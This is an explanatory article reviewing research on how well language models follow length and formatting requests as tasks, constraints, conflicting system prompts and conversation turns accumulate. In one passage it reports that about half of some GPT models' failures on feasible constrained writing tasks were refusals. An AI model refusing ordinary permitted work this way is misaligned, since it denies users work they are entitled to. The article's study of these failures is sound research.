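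The wording of the Fable 5 prompt supports the criticism. The prompt instructed Claude to write lists as sentences of the form "some things include: x, y, and z". The result is still a list, only without bullets, whereas good prose would also explain how the points relate and which matter most. The instruction was already in the autumn 2025 prompts, and Anthropic dropped it from the Fable 5.1 prompt.

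Still, Breunig is only one reader and gives no count of how often the problem occurs. The prompt may also have made little difference if the models had learned in training to write answers as separate points. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to developers who use Claude through its programming interface, so asking Fable 5 the same questions there, with and without the passage on lists, would show how much of the style came from the prompt.

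## When a style request competes with the task and other instructions

The strongest models usually keep to a short word limit or a ban on bullets when that is the only special demand in the prompt, but everyday prompts often contain more. A user might ask an assistant to compare the cost of two travel passes in plain prose, in under 80 words, while a system prompt adds a page of the developer's rules. The model could easily write prose if that were the only requirement, but it may fail when it also has to calculate the costs correctly and follow all the other instructions.

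### A second task in the same prompt

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second, unrelated task to 90 prompts from IFEval, each of which already had a small task and a constraint. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. The study covered three models and more than 8,000 prompts, and programs checked both the constraint and the answer to the second task.

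Without a second task, the models met 86–89% of the constraints. Adding one lowered compliance in all 18 combinations of model and task, by 1 to 21 percentage points (the abstract gives 2–21%), though half of these drops were small enough to be due to chance. The reasoning model o4-mini met 84% of constraints alongside one maths problem, 71% alongside three and 82% alongside five, so adding more maths did not always lower compliance.

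The effect depended heavily on the type of constraint:

| Constraint | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Reply entirely in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Exact number of bullets | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Capital letters only | −17 | −17 | −22 |
| No commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Number of words | 0 | 0 | −6 |

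*Change in compliance after adding one maths problem, in percentage points, from Mittal.*

With only six prompts per type, the individual figures are rough, but bans clearly held up better than required endings and structures. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a required ending matters only once, long after the instruction. The word-count result is weak evidence about brevity, because IFEval's word-count instructions include minimums.

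Many of the failures may occur because it was unclear which part of the reply the constraint covered. One prompt asked for a rap that ended with "Peace!" and nothing after it, then asked for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the rap correctly but went on to write the summary, so the reply as a whole failed. Another prompt asked for three dog names in exactly three bullets, then posed a problem about counting balloons. o4-mini gave the names in three bullets and worked through the problem in four more. A reader could reasonably think the limit applied only to the names. Mittal sorted 187 replies that got the second task right but broke a constraint the model had met when there was no second task. In the categories that account for 169 of them, the model typically followed the constraint in one part of the reply but not in another.

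The balloon problem also shows how a task can have its own default format. Nobody had asked for a list in that part of the reply, but step-by-step arithmetic is often written as one. A user who had banned bullets might have got the same list, although Mittal did not test this.

Constraints can also make answers less accurate. Mittal compares results from two different tests in reporting that o4-mini's GSM8K accuracy fell from 93% to 27% under a format constraint. The 93% is an average over single trivia, multiple-choice and maths questions with no constraint, and the 27% is for three maths problems in one prompt with a constraint. With a constraint, o4-mini scored 86% on a single maths problem and 54% on five. Mittal suggests that the model used its reasoning on the format at the expense of the maths. A limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may also have cut some answers short, but neither explains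 why the model did better on five problems than on three. Without a score for three problems and no constraint, we can't tell how much the constraint reduced accuracy.

### Several constraints at once

*COMPLEXIF*, released in November 2026, tests what happens when constraints accumulate. Xu and colleagues took requests from existing datasets and had a language model remove any formatting demands. Another model then played the user in a conversation of four to ten turns, with one to three constraints from IFBench worked into the user's messages. The model under test reads this conversation and writes only the final reply, which must satisfy every constraint. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 produced at least one fully compliant reply in eight attempts. After further filtering and balancing the mix of constraints and conversation lengths, they had 1,245 tasks.

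The 14 models had an average task-level pass rate of 25.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 48.4%. The scores are low largely because the constraints are much odder than "be brief". In one task, the last word of each sentence of a poem had to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Another constraint was to write a 26-sentence story whose sentences start with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never met it.

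A second set of 1,471 tasks is closer to ordinary use. It covers instructions about tone, persona, scope and the like, and LLM judges do most of the grading. Models satisfied 90.6% of the individual requirements. But each task had nearly seven requirements on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, satisfied all of them in 76.5% of tasks. The average pass rate was 75.7% for tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% for those with 15 to 20.

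As on IFEval, some decline is unavoidable, because one failure spoils the whole task. If failures were independent, a model that satisfies each constraint with probability *q* would satisfy all *k* with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. On the IFBench constraints, models passed 33.4% of single-constraint tasks on average. Independence would then predict pass rates of about 11% for two constraints and 4% for three, but the actual rates were well above that:

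| Constraints in the task | Actual pass rate | Predicted from single-constraint tasks | Predicted from tasks of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | – | – |
| 2 | 20.5% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4% | 6% |

*Average pass rates from Xu and colleagues, with the rates that independence would predict.*

Part of the gap arises because the constraints in the larger tasks were easier. Models satisfied 40.1% of the constraints in two-constraint tasks, compared with 33.4% in one-constraint tasks. The selection process probably caused this, since a very hard constraint is less likely to get through the eight attempts when the reply has to satisfy other constraints too. The last column of the table adjusts for this by using each model's success rate on individual constraints in tasks of the same size.

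The remaining gap is about three points for two constraints and six for three. Xu and colleagues attribute it to differences between tasks, some of which make every constraint hard to meet. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 60% of the time in easy tasks and 20% of the time in hard ones, with equal numbers of both. It satisfies 40% overall, so if we treat the constraints as independent, we would expect it to satisfy two at once 16% of the time. But it satisfies both in 36% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones, an average of 20%.

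Combinations of instructions can also be harder to follow than the individual instructions suggest. Mittal tested prompts that set both a word count and an exact number of bullets, and all three models satisfied both 15 to 22 percentage points less often than for a typical pair of constraints. Each condition had only ten prompts, but the conflict is plausible because each bullet needs enough words to make its point, so the number of bullets affects the length.

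### From a handful of rules to dozens

Two studies from summer 2026 tested larger numbers of constraints. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to 12 constraints, all checked by programs. With eight constraints, models met 41% of the constraints overall, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint in more than half of the tasks with six constraints, while twelve of the other models had fallen below half by three constraints.

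In this study, unlike in *COMPLEXIF*, each constraint also became harder to satisfy as others joined it. This formula fits the average success rate on individual constraints:

$$\text{compliance rate} = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value, so the rate falls from 72% with one constraint to 61% with three and 41% with eight. Vasileva checked that the larger tasks did not contain harder constraints. *COMPLEXIF* may have missed such a decline because its selection process favoured easier constraints in the larger tasks.

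Compliance fell most for structural constraints. Models nearly always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so just 40% of the time across all the tasks that included it. They obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 90% of the time overall, which agrees with Mittal's finding that bans are fairly robust.

Vasileva found that most failures were nearly independent. The main exceptions were constraints on the same feature of the reply, such as its number of sentences, which tended to fail together. Requests for brevity, no bullets and no headings may well fail together too, because a model that returns to its usual structured answer breaks all three. Multiplying the separate compliance rates would then underestimate the chance of a fully compliant reply, but a reply that failed would also break more of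 the requests.

Some failures in this study had little to do with handling several constraints at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on possible tasks were refusals, and some reasoning models used up their output limit before finishing. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules that were always included set a word range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words.

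| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

*Share of essays that obeyed every rule, from Eliav.*

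A model can obey most of its 80 rules and still score near zero. If it had an independent 95% chance of obeying each one, it would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. But this compounding doesn't fully explain the drop in scores. Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules implies that it obeyed each one about 99.4% of the time, if failures were independent. At that rate, 77% of its essays with 40 rules would have been perfect, but only 23.8% were.

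The five fixed rules give clearer evidence that other instructions can interfere with a style request. Eliav reports that the score on those five alone still reached its floor by 80 rules. The long list may have distracted the models, or working dozens of required words into an essay may have made the word range and paragraph count harder to meet. Either way, a model can fail at a familiar length or layout request because of the other instructions around it. Few users write 80 rules, but a developer's system prompt can be long, and a user's request for brevity adds to it.

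### Whether reasoning helps

Xu and colleagues ran the same models on *COMPLEXIF* with different reasoning settings. Switching reasoning on raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and of Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B, whose reasoning can't be turned off, rose from 12.7% at low effort to 23.1% at high effort. Output from the Qwen models grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, and nearly all of the increase was presumably reasoning rather than a longer answer.

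Earlier work seems to show the opposite. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval when told to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B had the largest drop, from 75.2% to 59.0%. But most of these models had no special training in reasoning, and the prompt made them do something they would not normally do. Built-in reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without it and 90.2% with it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

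The benchmarks also leave different amounts of room for improvement. A model that already meets 90% of IFEval's simple constraints has little to gain from planning, whereas careful checking helps with *COMPLEXIF*'s awkward word patterns. Similarly, in the game of Taboo, gpt-oss-20b broke far fewer word bans with reasoning on. Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning helped with exact requirements, such as valid JSON or a set number of capitalised words. It hurt when the model concentrated on content and exceeded a word limit, or added an explanation nobody had requested.

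Those last two failures matter most to a user who wants a short answer. Li and colleagues also found that models attended less to the words of the constraint while writing an answer if they had written out their reasoning first. They suggest that this partly explains the decline, though the measurement doesn't establish that lower attention caused the failures.

Planning is not always enough, even in newer models. When Vasileva told three of them to plan before writing, they did not consistently handle more constraints than they did with a prompt of the same length that did not ask for a plan. Having a model check and revise its finished reply helped two of the three slightly.

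These results favour built-in reasoning for exact, difficult constraints, and give little reason to tell an ordinary model to think step by step about a simple constraint. They don't show whether reasoning makes a model less likely to return to its default style, because *COMPLEXIF*'s constraints, like the rest of IFBench, mostly test skill rather than habit.

### When the system prompt asks for something else

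An assistant can also disregard a style request because someone with more authority has asked for a different style. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "Chain of Command". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, lists the levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user and guideline, with later instructions overriding earlier ones at the same level. A user's request for plain prose therefore outranks a default about formatting but not a developer's instruction, so an assistant that keeps using bullets after a user objects may be following the developer's instruction, as OpenAI intends.

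Models vary widely in how often they follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's request. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible requests, such as JSON against plain prose or bulleted against numbered lists. Every model met the requests at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system prompt asked for one and the user for the other, the rate at which models followed the system prompt ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

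A system prompt also comes first, so its position might matter as much as its authority. To check this, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both requests in the user's message. Three models gave an instruction more weight when it came from the system prompt than they did in that test, three gave it less, and two gave it about the same.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, October 2026) found a similar split among 14 open models. It tested five types of conflict, including output format. An instruction placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions in every Qwen model, but won most of them in the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow an order of authority among instructions. Such training evidently can work, although neither study tested the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

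It is difficult to judge whether a model has resolved a conflict between instructions correctly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of LLM judges, includes a case where the system prompt asks for three bullets and four paragraphs, while the user asks for five bullets and two paragraphs. A judge criticised the reply that followed the system prompt for disregarding the user. Training a model on that judge's scores could teach it to ignore formatting instructions in system prompts.

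Models also rarely tell the user that a conflict exists. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for phrases that signal a conflict and found them in at most 2.9% of the replies that complied with one of two conflicting instructions.

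## Whether compliance falls as a conversation grows

In the Lisbon conversation, nothing conflicted with the style request, yet the assistant broke it at the third turn. One possible reason is drift, a fall in compliance as the conversation goes on. Most early tests did not isolate drift, because they added new instructions during the conversation.

### Early tests

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Multi-IF, a benchmark from the same year, expands IFEval's prompts into three-turn conversations. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), Multi-IF has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. The survey also describes MT-Eval, another 2024 benchmark, on which most models did much worse over several turns than in one. Their errors compounded, and their performance dropped more when the relevant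 text was further back in the conversation.

Multi-IF adds instructions turn by turn, so a model has more instructions to follow at the third turn than at the first. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) notes that its single-prompt tasks can be extended in the same way. Compliance then falls as the number of instructions rises, much as it does when they all arrive in one prompt, so a lower score at a later turn doesn't show that the model has lost track of an earlier request. People cope well as instructions accumulate. For *MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of conversations involving images, human raters wrote reference answers that followed an average of 94% of the instructions given so far.

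MultiChallenge (2025) uses conversations of about ten turns to test for several failures, including forgetting an earlier instruction. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that frontier models scored below 50% on it. Those scores show that the task was hard for the models, but because MultiChallenge grades only the reply to the last message, they don't show whether the models would have followed the same instruction better a few turns earlier.

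### Fifty turns with a standing request

*SEQUOR*, released in May 2026, is the most direct test of drift so far. It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which simulated users with different jobs and interests ask open questions about their day. In the simplest version, the user gives a constraint in the first message and tells the model to follow it in every reply. The user never repeats the constraint or complains when the model breaks it. Each model writes all its own replies, so its early lapses stay in the context.

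The constraints come from a pool of 1,446 that people used in real chats and that models usually don't meet by default. Some of the published examples are ordinary style requests, such as writing two paragraphs, staying under 200 characters, or leaving out titles and numbering. Others ask for Azerbaijani, Shakespearean English or the speech of a gangster. The researchers don't report results by type, so the overall figures may not hold as well for length and formatting constraints.

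GPT-OSS 120B judged each reply separately. The researchers tested it on replies that other models had deliberately written to satisfy or break a constraint. It wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant replies and wrongly passed 0.7% of the noncompliant ones. The compliance rates are therefore probably a little too low, but there is no obvious reason why the judge would become stricter as the conversation goes on, because it sees only one reply at a time.

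The researchers tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in five kinds of conversation. The first had one constraint throughout, and the second had three from the start. In the third, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. In the fourth, the researchers added constraints one at a time until there were three. The fifth mixed additions and replacements at random. The table shows how far compliance fell for seven of the models.

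| Model | One constraint | Three from the start | One, replaced every 10 turns | Up to three, added 10 turns apart | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
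| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

*Fall in compliance from turn 1 to turn 50, in percentage points, from SEQUOR.*

These falls are differences in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. Each set has 200 conversations, so one conversation changes the result by half a point. Nearly all the published figures for individual models are multiples of 0.5, which relative falls would not be. The paper's text gives 63 rather than 65 for constraints added over time, apparently because that figure also includes the conversations with additions every five turns.

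With one constraint, compliance fell by an average of 26 points over 49 further turns, or about half a point per turn if the decline was even. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had the best results overall, lost 10.5 points, while Gemma 3 4B lost 54.5. The score for a single turn has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, so GLM-4.7-Flash's fall of 4.5 points could be due to chance, but the average fall is far too large to be.

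The score fell further, by 38 points, when there were three constraints from the start. This is partly because a reply passes only if it satisfies all three. If the chance of satisfying each constraint falls from 90% to 75%, and failures are independent, the chance of satisfying all three falls from 73% to 42%, a drop of 31 points rather than 15.

The 65-point fall is a poor measure of drift because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. Still, adding constraints one at a time did seem to reduce compliance. After the third constraint was added, compliance was lower than in conversations that started with three, even though two of the constraints were more recent. The researchers suggest that models have trouble either retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. A user who asks for shorter answers, then for no bullets, then for no bold may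 therefore get worse compliance than one who asks for all three at the start.

### Old requests and missing requests

When a new constraint replaced the old one, average compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A general inability to follow instructions in a long context therefore can't explain why compliance with constraints given much earlier declined. Harder questions late in the conversation can't explain it either, because all the sets use the same sequences of questions.

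The age of a request only partly explains the fall in compliance. When the constraint was replaced every ten turns, the one in force at turn 50 was nine turns old, yet average compliance was 23 points lower than at turn 1. That fall was nearly as large as for a constraint that was 49 turns old. The researchers also observed that compliance often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn. A new request late in a conversation apparently takes effect at once but loses its effect sooner than one made at the start.

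The decline could also have happened simply because the model no longer received the constraint. When a conversation grew longer than a model could read, the researchers dropped the oldest turns, and in the simplest conversations the constraint appeared only in the first turn. The researchers rule out this explanation only for the mixed conversations, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

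Conversation lengths suggest that missing text mattered little for most models. Most could read between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and the average conversation with one constraint had about 41,000. Gemini can read more than a million tokens and its conversations averaged 34,000, so its 10.5-point fall in compliance must have another cause. Llama 3.3 70B's conversations averaged 28,000 tokens, and its compliance fell by 30 points. GPT-OSS 120B is the most doubtful case. Its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length, so many may have lost their first turn. But its compliance also fell by 41 points in the mixed conversations, where the request was always present.

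### Little change over the first dozen turns

Xu and colleagues found no similar decline over the four to ten turns of *COMPLEXIF*'s conversations. The share of tasks that models solved rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The result was similar for tasks with one, two and three constraints. Models also satisfied constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

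This conflicts with *SEQUOR* less than it seems to. A fall of about two points between four and ten turns would be within the margin of error. Over those six turns, compliance would fall about three points at SEQUOR's average rate, but only about one at Gemini's. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks score different things, but a decline as gradual as Gemini's could easily go undetected over six turns. *COMPLEXIF* also tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

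Its design also makes drift harder to detect. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every reply before the final one, so a tested model's own lapses are never in its context. In ordinary use, an assistant that slips into bullets once has that reply in its context at the next turn and may copy the format.

How the tasks were selected may also hide some drift. Each task needed one compliant reply in eight attempts, and the conversation lengths were then balanced. If longer conversations make compliance harder, these steps would have removed some of the evidence.

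The benchmark's unusual constraints were also so difficult that models satisfied only 37.5% of them on average. If a model can't meet a constraint at the fourth turn, its compliance can't fall much by the tenth.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven newer models with constraints closer to ordinary use. Each conversation in their benchmark has one standing constraint, followed by questions that make it harder to keep. For example, a user who has requested exactly three bullet points in every reply might then ask for the pros and cons of several approaches. A reply passes if it answers the question and satisfies the constraint.

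On average, 90.9% of replies passed at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no clear trend in between. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 96% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 92% to 88%. With 25 conversations per model at each turn, each drop was one extra failure. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by more, from 64% to 54%.

Gemini's failures may not all concern the constraint. In a separate check of ten replies, it answered the question itself adequately only four times.

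Together, these results make drift an unlikely explanation for a lapse at the third turn, at least in a strong model. The lapse may instead be due to chance or to the question itself. In the Lisbon conversation, the first two questions had short answers, while the one about a rainy day invited a list of suggestions. A user who sees two compliant replies and then a long one may mistake the effect of the question for an effect of the conversation's length.

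### From turn 12 to turn 50

Zhu and Yuan also ran two smaller tests of longer conversations, which give different impressions. The first used 40 scenarios and three models. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 92.5% at turn 20 to 87.5% at turn 30 and 82.5% at turn 50, a total drop of four conversations. From turn 20 to turn 50, DeepSeek V4 Flash's pass rate fell from 100% to 95% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 47.5% to 32.5%.

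The second test left out Gemini and gave the other six models 12 scenarios about numbers, format and logical rules. This time a program checked only whether the models followed the constraint. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each broke one constraint at turn 12, none at turn 30 and one at turn 50, so neither did worse at the end than at turn 12.

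Five of the seven failures at turn 50 were on numerical constraints, and all five involved counting something in the reply. The 48 replies on format and logical rules had only two failures. A request for a particular number of words may therefore be more likely to fail late in a conversation than a request for a particular layout. But counting is also hard in a single reply, and the paper doesn't give the compliance rate for numerical constraints at turn 12 for comparison.

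All these samples are small, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, it gives the average for format constraints in the main test as both 91.4% and 85.5%. The results are better evidence that strong models can keep most constraints for 50 turns than of exactly how fast compliance declines.

In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept up the voice of a Victorian letter-writer for eight turns, then answered an emotional message with "That's a great point!" and returned to an ordinary assistant's style. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to answer only in numbered lists of three items, but six turns later it wrote a paragraph that made three points and then added a fourth. The usual complaint is the opposite, that models write lists when users want prose. In 70 of the 79 failures in the main test, the model could still state the constraint when asked.

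Compliance need not keep falling. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* cites 2025 work by Dongre and colleagues, who found that models' drift from a goal settled at a stable level. In the paper's own tests, models developed ideas within a fixed brief, and their adherence under pressure levelled off after the second turn. In *SEQUOR*, however, average compliance with one constraint was near its lowest point at turn 50.

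### When requests keep changing

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark that imitates everyday conversations. Its simulated users add, remove and modify constraints, switch topics and return to old ones. A conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row, because the user is then assumed to have lost patience.

GPT-5 did best of the ten models. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it satisfied every active constraint in 14.1 of them. Its longest unbroken run of successes averaged 8.8 turns. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 11.4 successful turns, and Llama 4 Maverick 3.9. The successful turns needn't be consecutive and the requests keep changing, so the 14.1 figure doesn't measure how long GPT-5 follows a standing request.

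GPT-5's failures tended to cluster. It satisfied all the constraints in 73% of its turns. If each turn had an independent 27% chance of failure, three failures in a row would take about 68 turns on average, but its conversations ended after 19. Compliance may have worsened as constraints accumulated, or a constraint the model couldn't satisfy may often have stayed in force for several turns, causing a failure each time. The published averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

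Jia and colleagues highlight sharp drops in the number of surviving conversations at turns 4–5 and 11–12, which they attribute to limits on how much complexity models can track. The first drop is partly a product of the rules for ending a conversation. No conversation can end before the third turn, so all those that begin with three failures end together. The drop around turn 11 is more interesting, but it could reflect the growing number of instructions rather than the number of turns.

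The benchmark gives better evidence about which requests models still follow after these changes. Models did best when they had to include or exclude particular content, and worst when they had to plan a whole reply and keep track of its words or characters. This agrees with the single-reply studies, in which models followed bans on words well but not requests for exact lengths.

### Drift within one long task

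A model can also become less compliant without any new messages from the user. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a file of standing instructions at the start of a session. One instruction was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the same short comment. The comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions from sessions without the instruction, so any compliance was a response to the instruction.

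In the main set of sessions, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% compliance rate means odds of 4 to 1. After ten more functions, a steady decline at this rate would lower those odds to about 2.2 to 1, or a compliance rate of 69%.

The decline varied by task and type of file. It was steep when the agent built an analytics page, where the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function, and milder when it reorganised a sidebar. There was no overall downward trend when it set up a login system. In the sidebar and analytics tasks, compliance kept falling in files for individual components but stayed high in files for whole pages and layouts.

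In about two-thirds of the sessions with the instruction, the agent omitted the comment at least once, and the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still included the comment in 55% of the functions that followed. Users who complain about formatting describe a similar on-and-off pattern.

McMillan noticed the trend only while analysing the data and says it needs independent replication. The agent also worked from a single prompt, so the study measures drift across the agent's output, not across turns of conversation. For length and formatting, the closest parallel is probably a long report that begins in plain paragraphs and switches to bullets halfway through.

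### Models not yet tested

The evidence on long conversations comes mostly from models that are no longer the strongest available. The only proprietary model in *SEQUOR* is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small one. Only Zhu and Yuan tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as far as turn 50, and their tests were small. *COMPLEXIF* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in conversations of at most ten turns.

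None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Compliance usually fell less in each study's strongest models than in its weakest, so the newer models may well drift less, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor results show that a capable model can still be unreliable. The studies also didn't test the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps, which may add their own instructions or trim old messages, so a request could stop working sooner in an app than when researchers send the whole conversation to the model.

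## Why a request loses its hold over several turns

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why a model follows a style request early in a conversation but not later. The request may have dropped out of the text the model receives. It may still be there but get less attention as other text piles up. The model may be able to state the request correctly but fail to apply it when it writes. Or the model may copy the style of its own earlier replies, so that one lapse leads to another.

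These explanations can all be true at once, but each predicts something different:

| Explanation | When compliance should fall | Whether the model can still state the request |
|---|---|---|
| The request has left the context | Suddenly, once the conversation outgrows the available space | No |
| The request gets less attention | Gradually, as text accumulates | Probably, but less reliably |
| The model doesn't apply the request | When a new message favours another style, even in a short conversation | Yes |
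| The model copies earlier replies | After the first lapse, and more after each further one | Yes |

### Requests that drop out of the context

Researchers can rule out a missing request more easily than the other causes, because they control what the model reads. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on research plans with a fixed set of constraints. Adherence fell over six turns, even though the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Most of the 50-turn conversations in *SEQUOR* also fitted within the models' context windows. A missing request therefore can't explain most of the decline in these tests.

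A request could still be lost in an app that trims old messages or replaces them with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. A summary might omit a request for plain prose, but it also removes most of the text that competes with the request. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measured drift in the assistant's persona during long coding sessions, found that compaction neither reset the drift nor made it much worse. This is only weak evidence against the idea that length alone causes drift, because a summary can preserve the tone of the text it replaces.

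### Less attention for the request

A model's attention weights show how strongly it draws on each earlier token when generating the next one. Many units called *attention heads* do this in parallel. Each head's weights add up to 100%, so new text takes weight away from earlier text. If a head spread its attention evenly, a ten-token request would get 10% of it in a context of 100 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 10,000.

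*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that this causes drift. In its test, two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts on topics such as answer format, character and language. Each prompt has a test question and a short program that scores the answer from 0 to 1.

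For example, the assistant's system prompt might be "Always reply in French." To score a round, the researchers replace the user's message with the question "What do you do in London as a tourist?" and a program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. Because the test question is set in advance, a drop in the score can't result from harder questions late in the conversation.

In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as a conversation went on. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better, but its score still fell by about 10%.

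The researchers then measured how much attention a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, paid to its system prompt. This share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where |*s*| is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the weight on token *i* when the context has *t* tokens. With even attention, π(*t*) would be |*s*|/*t*, which falls smoothly no matter who wrote the new text. In the one head whose results the paper plots, the share instead stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns.

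Li and colleagues explain these steps geometrically. A model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and they assume that the system prompt's tokens lie within a narrow cone. The model builds its reply from the existing context, so the reply stays close to the cone. A user's message can introduce new directions, which widen the cone so that the system prompt occupies a smaller part of it.

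The proof covers a simplified model without feed-forward networks, the components that did most to promote the banned word in Rana's study of word bans. It also treats the user's tokens as random directions. Under that assumption, the cone is practically certain to fill the space after slightly more than four tokens per dimension. For the 70B model, which has 8,192 dimensions, that means over 32,000 tokens, but Llama 2 could read only 4,096. A further result describes partial widening, but it covers which directions are possible, not how often the model uses each one.

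Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that drift and falling attention occur together. They also measured drift and attention in models of different sizes. When they raised the 70B model's attention to its system prompt, it followed the prompt more consistently. That supports their explanation, though extra attention might help even if a lack of it had not caused the drift. Training with human feedback seems to help a little, since the chat version of Llama 2 7B paid more attention to the system prompt than the base model did, but the share of attention on the prompt still declined.

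### Testing the attention explanation

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the cause more directly in small open models. Xiang gave a model two prompts that differed in a single word, for example, or in language. The same human-written text followed both prompts, so any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens, *t*:

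$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

These values apply to all but the first layers of the trained models. At these rates, 20–28% of the difference remains when the text becomes ten times as long.

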